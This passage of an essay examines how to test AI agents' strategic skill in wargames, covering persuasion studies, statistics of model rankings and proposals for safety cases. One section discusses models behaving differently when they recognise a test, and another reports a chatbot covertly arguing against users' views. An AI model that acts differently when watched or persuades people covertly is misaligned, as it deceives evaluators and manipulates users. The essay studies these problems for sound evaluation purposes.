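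In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7p more, and those who talked to an AI model gave about 21p more.

In one part of the research, a reasonable-looking limit hid the AI models' advantage. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and speeds, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A tester who set this limit to make the contest fair would have found no AI advantage over the best human debaters. The limit would be realistic for two governments exchanging short formal notes, but not for an AI agent that could hold thousands of long conversations online.

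The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world.

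These results are relevant to war mainly when one side needs to persuade willing listeners, such as donors or voters in an allied country, as Zelensky did when he appealed for Western support. They are weaker evidence on whether AI could talk an enemy government into a ceasefire. The participants were strangers who had agreed to discuss domestic policy, whereas a government has its own advisers and interests and may refuse to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested. The experiment on covert persuasion suggests that slipping propaganda into everyday chatbot conversations would achieve little, though the experiment covered only one policy.

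### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test, so its score may not describe what it does elsewhere. This doesn't require an intent to deceive. Human players are also bolder in a wargame because they know that nobody will die.

The same overall score can hide different win rates in the games a model does not recognise as tests. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its wargames as tests, and its win rate is a in those games and b in the rest. Its overall score is then ra + (1 − r)b. If the score is 40% and the model never recognises a test, b is also 40%. If it recognises half the games and wins 20% of them, it must win 60% of the others (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40). If it instead wins 60% of the games it recognises, it wins only 20% of the others.

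The same score could therefore hide ability or exaggerate it. Playing more games would estimate the 40% more precisely, but wouldn't show which of these models the testers had. This problem isn't limited to wargames. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that it affects most benchmarks.

### What would count as evidence of hidden ability?

Sceptics can reasonably object that hidden ability is easy to claim but hard to disprove. If an agent loses, its defenders can blame the menu of options, the prompt or the time limit. If it loses again under better conditions, they can ask for further improvements. They can always make this argument because nobody can try every prompt.

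But failing a thorough test can be strong evidence that an agent lacks an ability. Suppose Reyes's staff think there is a 20% chance that an agent can plan a successful river defence, and suppose an agent without this ability would always fail the test. If an agent with the ability would pass a weak test only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that it has the ability to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8), or about 15%. If it would pass a thorough test 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2%.

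The best evidence that a test hid a model's ability is that the same model fails with a short time limit but succeeds with a longer one. McFadyen and colleagues point out that when scores are still rising at the largest budget, the test has measured only part of what the model can achieve. Scores that level off are harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability or may be held back by poor memory management.

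People who suspect a hidden ability should therefore say in advance which change to the test would reveal it and how much the score should rise. For agent D, they might predict that allowing moves outside the menu will raise its success rate by at least 20 percentage points. If the rate rises by only two points, they were wrong about the menu, and they shouldn't then defend the claim by blaming the umpire instead.

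The testers should also let human players write their own moves. If Reyes's officers improve as much as D does, the menu was hiding their ability too, and D's improvement is no reason to rank it above them.

How much unproven ability Reyes should allow for depends on the decision she is making. She shouldn't trust her river to a skill that D has never shown. But if the enemy has a copy of D, she would be wise to post a guard at the dam in case D has the skill after all.

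## What test would show whether an AI's strategic skill transfers?

The most direct test would be to give some armies an AI adviser and others none, send them all to war and compare the results. This would be unethical because it would risk lives to test software. It also wouldn't work well, because wars are few and no two are alike. Each war also happens only once, so if Colonel Reyes followed an AI agent's advice and held her river, we wouldn't know whether she would have held it anyway. Counting the victories of governments that already use AI advisers would also be misleading, because those governments probably have richer and better armies.

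Researchers need substitutes for war to test an agent's strategic skill. Each substitute keeps some features of war and leaves out others, so an agent that does well in several is more likely to do well in a real war than an agent that scores very high in only one.

### Games that open up step by step

Researchers could rank the same agents in a series of games, each more open than the last. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified games partly by how much creativity they allow players and umpires. In Reyes's case, the first game might offer five moves and use a table to determine their outcomes. In the second, agents would write their own moves and an umpire would judge them. In the third, a neighbouring country and the local mayor would join as players, and the agents would have to decide for themselves what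 was worth defending.

If the ranking stays the same at every step, that is some reason to expect it to hold in war, which is even more open. But the step from the most open game to a war may be larger than all the earlier steps together, because in every game the agents still have a briefing, an umpire and opponents who face no real danger.

A series like this could also help explain escalation. In the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discuss why AI models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended. Yet League and Dawson's AI players avoided war when they set their own aims and wrote their own moves. Open-ended stakes differ from open-ended moves, so researchers should change one at a time.

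### Forecasts with dates

Agents can also forecast moves in ongoing wars. Every Monday, researchers could ask an agent whether a particular town will change hands by Sunday, record the answer, and score it a week later. The result can't be in the agent's training text because it hasn't happened yet, and it doesn't depend on a designer's model. This is the only substitute that uses the moves of a real enemy at war.

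AI systems now rival the best human forecasters in general contests such as the Metaculus Cup. In most wars, though, one week looks much like the last, so simple accuracy is a poor measure of forecasting skill. If a town changes hands in 5% of weeks, a forecaster who always predicts that it won't will be right 95% of the time.

The Brier score is more informative. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0, so lower scores are better. If changes occur in 5% of weeks, a forecaster who always says 5% scores about 0.048 (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²). One who says 40% before each change and 3% in other weeks scores about 0.019 (0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.03²).

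However, a forecaster doesn't have to command anyone, and an agent might foresee an attack without knowing how to stop it. The enemy also has no reason to deceive an agent whose forecasts nobody uses, but would have one as soon as Reyes began to act on them.

### History with a different answer

Past wars offer many more cases, but models have been trained on accounts of them. League and Dawson propose starting with a scenario that matches the historical record, then gradually changing it to find the point where a model stops repeating history and starts to reason. They expect a model with detailed information about the game world to be more likely to try something new.

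The simplest change is to disguise the names, as *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) did with real conflicts when it compared how six models behaved in English and Turkish. Researchers could go further by changing the scenario itself. In one based on France in 1940, for example, they could make the Ardennes roads flooded so that the main German attack has to come somewhere else.

Suppose a model's success rate at defending France falls from 90% to 50% after this change. The new version might just be harder, so the researchers also give both versions to students who have never studied the campaign. If the students' rate falls only from 60% to 55%, the model has lost 35 points more than they have, and much of its original score probably came from memory.

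But nobody knows the right answer to an altered historical case, because that war never happened. The more researchers change the history, the more they depend on an umpire or a simulation to decide which plans work.

### Opponents who change tactics

William McCarty Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, thought a good game needed "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", according to CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*. An agent that plays only against fixed programs never faces such an enemy. Researchers could test an agent by letting people study its past games before playing it again, as Kellin Pelrine did when he beat a Go bot.

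In October 2026 the US Marine Corps announced a similar event, the "Mindgame Tournament", in which people play online against an AI opponent in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, a commercial wargame, and Strategy Robot developed the AI opponent. According to the announcement, the AI uses computational game theory and adjusts its strategy during the game, unlike a scripted opponent.

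The tournament was due to start on 1 December and run until 1 April 2027, and the organisers have not yet published results. The four-month schedule could be useful because it may give players time to look for the AI opponent's weaknesses. Suppose the AI wins 80% of its games in December and 50% in March. The players may have learned to beat it, or the weaker players may have dropped out, leaving it to face better ones. The organisers would need to follow the same players throughout to tell the difference.

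Players will also have a language model that discusses their games with them and suggests improvements. The organisers could learn whether it helps by giving it to a random half of the players. Both sides play in the same software, Command, so a win could still come from a quirk in how it models missiles or radar.

An AI opponent that wins may still be a poor imitation of a real enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates whether an AI adversary can behave realistically and coherently as a crisis unfolds, using a wargame about NATO in the Arctic. Wolfe notes that people have paid far less attention to AI as an adversary than to AI as an adviser.

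### Exercises with real staffs

Armies could also give AI advisers to a random half of the headquarters in a series of exercises. The staff officers would be tired and would use real radios, and some reports would arrive late. Researchers could see whether the officers take the advice and whether they are right to, which they can't learn from games between models.

Such work is at an early stage. The CIA's *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a trial that paired six human players with AI agents that each had a set temperament. It reports preliminary findings that conversational AI could help intelligence officers. Six players are enough to try out the idea but too few to measure how much the AI helps.

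Slow adjudication also limits how many games a staff can play. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

Exercises are best at testing near transfer, such as whether an agent's fuel plan works with real trucks. They reveal much less about whether an enemy government would negotiate, because officers from the same army usually play the enemy.

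### One study in detail

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish between games for teaching, games for exploring a problem, and analytic games, which use data to answer a specific question. They complain that people often treat exploratory games as analytic ones. An analytic game needs at least two versions that differ only in the thing under study, repeated play, and random assignment of players to versions.

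The game SIGNAL lets researchers change which weapons each player has. Its creators used it to test the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, and found some support for it.

David Banks objects to this approach in an abstract on the site *wargaming research*. He argues that experimental standards remove most of what makes wargames distinctive and can't explain why some famous games produced meaningful results. Captain Roberts's U-boat game in Liverpool supports his argument, since it taught useful tactics without a control group. But Roberts could check his conclusions against the next convoy battle. Researchers who study AI agents usually have no real battle to check theirs against, so they need controls more.

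Suppose researchers hypothesize that models which do better in a closed wargame will also do better in an open one. The closed game is a river game with fixed moves, and the open one is a campaign between invented countries, played against human Red teams. Six models each play the river game 200 times and then play the campaign.

The campaign has four versions. The aim is either to hold a province or to keep the peace without losing the province, and players either choose moves from a menu or write their own. Each of the six models plays each version four times, for 96 games in all.

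For comparison, 24 teams of officers play the river game and then each version of the campaign once, for another 96 games. If the two scores are closely related for the officers but not for the models, the river game measures something in people that it doesn't measure in models. If the scores are unrelated for both groups, the river game is probably a poor test for both.

The researchers assign Red teams at random and don't tell them whether they face people or a model, because people play differently against models. A clerk rewrites all the orders in one format so that the umpires don't favor well-written ones.

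Three umpires judge each game independently, and the researchers use the median ruling. Weeks later, each umpire rules again on a sample of the same moves, so the researchers can measure how often umpires disagree with their own earlier rulings. The final score counts how far the player achieved the aim and what forces and public support remain for the following month, so that players have a reason to plan beyond the end of the game.

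Two of Epstein's proposals would help here. One is to publish an "adjudication statement", a paragraph explaining how the umpires reached their rulings. The other is to check before any game that the rules allow a peaceful outcome. If no sequence of moves could lead to peace, the researchers can't say that a model chose war.

They should also publish their predictions before the first game, including the size of the correlation and the effect of the menu. Otherwise they could try many measures and report only the one that worked. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰).

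### Why six models are too few

Even with 192 campaign games, the comparison between models would be weak. Researchers can compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Suppose the river game ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the campaign ranks them B, A, D, C, E, F. Four models move one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Six models can finish in 720 orders. Of these, 12 agree with the first ranking at least this well, and another 12 are at least this close to its reverse. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a correlation this strong in either direction would be 24/720, or 3.3%, so the result is significant at the 5% level.

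If E and F also swap places, ρ falls to 0.83. The probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance is 42/720, or 5.8%, so the correlation isn't significant. With six models, a real but moderate relationship would usually go undetected. Small groups of models are common. *The Shibboleth Effect* tested six, as did Solopova and colleagues in their comparison with American students.

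Playing the river game 2,000 times instead of 200 would make each model's score more precise, but there would still be only six models. The correlation would have to reach about 0.65 with ten models, about 0.45 with 20, and about 0.41 with the 24 teams of officers. Adding models helps less if they come from the same few companies, because similar training may give them similar strengths and weaknesses.

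Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking whether training in wargames improves one model. They could take a model with public weights, train several copies on wargames and several others on the same amount of unrelated material, and compare the two groups in the campaign. This would test whether a skill carries over, but not whether models' scores predict how they will do in war.

### League and Dawson's programme

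League and Dawson propose three studies, in order of priority. The first, their test of whether aims or menus cause escalation, would need only a few hundred games. The second would use the altered histories. The third would repeat both with many models to see whether researchers can learn anything about language models in general or only about one model at a time.

League and Dawson want to store the models on their own computers, because a company might otherwise update a model in the middle of a study. But the most advanced models are usually available only through their developers, so League and Dawson might end up studying weaker models than governments use. They would study that difference too.

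They suggest judging a model's play by comparing it with solutions from game theory, with historical cases and with human players. They admit that none of these comparisons fully solves the problem for nuclear war, for which there is no data. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and they think the programme will need the national laboratories' help.

This order makes sense because the cheapest study addresses the most alarming finding. But all three studies would take place inside games, so researchers would also have to test the same models with dated forecasts or in exercises to find out whether the results hold outside games.

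### Should AI wargames need a safety case?

Governments may want to use AI wargames before researchers have done this work. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that wargames that use language models should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is auditable if other people can check it.

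In their 2025 review, they and their colleagues wrote that AI was rapidly approaching human experts' ability in strategic planning and would one day surpass it. But they see a danger in letting one language model play the governments, decide what their moves achieve and summarise the lessons. If the model wrongly predicts that threats make enemies back down, it will make threats as a player and rule as umpire that they worked.

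Matlin and Riedl name five ways in which these games can fail. The examples show how Reyes's staff might encounter each one.

| Failure mode | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The staff have already decided to attack, and present the game as independent support for their choice |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that the southern ford is impassable, and nobody can find out why |
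| Role collapse | The model playing the enemy general starts to reason like a helpful adviser to Reyes |
| Escalation through adjudication | The model umpire describes a troop movement as an attack, and both sides respond to a war that neither started |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Neither the players nor the umpire thinks of the dam |

Matlin and Riedl think ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. A single game in which an agent obeys a false radio order exposes a weakness. But if the agent resists false orders in 100 independent games, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per game, at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the kinds of deception tested.

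One objection is that human wargames do not meet such a standard, although governments have used them for two centuries. League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed did not adequately measure statistical significance, account for errors and biases, or run enough controls. They think AI should be judged against human play, not perfection. A defence ministry's decision might be no safer if it rejected an AI wargame for lack of a safety case and relied instead on one afternoon's game among retired officials.

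This is a good argument against holding only AI wargames to a strict standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is too strict. It could equally justify demanding more of human games. Human games also have some protection against error that games run by one model lack, because players can dispute an umpire's ruling and different experts tend to make different mistakes. A single model can repeat the same mistake in 10,000 games, and a busy minister may take the number of games as strong evidence.

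The amount of evidence required should depend on the decision, regardless of who played the wargame. If Reyes gets the idea from an AI wargame that the enemy might flood the ford, she can post a guard at the dam without asking for a safety case, because little is lost if the idea is wrong. But before her government acts on an AI wargame's prediction that the enemy will surrender after a first strike, it should demand a safety case, and it should ask for comparable evidence if the prediction comes from human generals.
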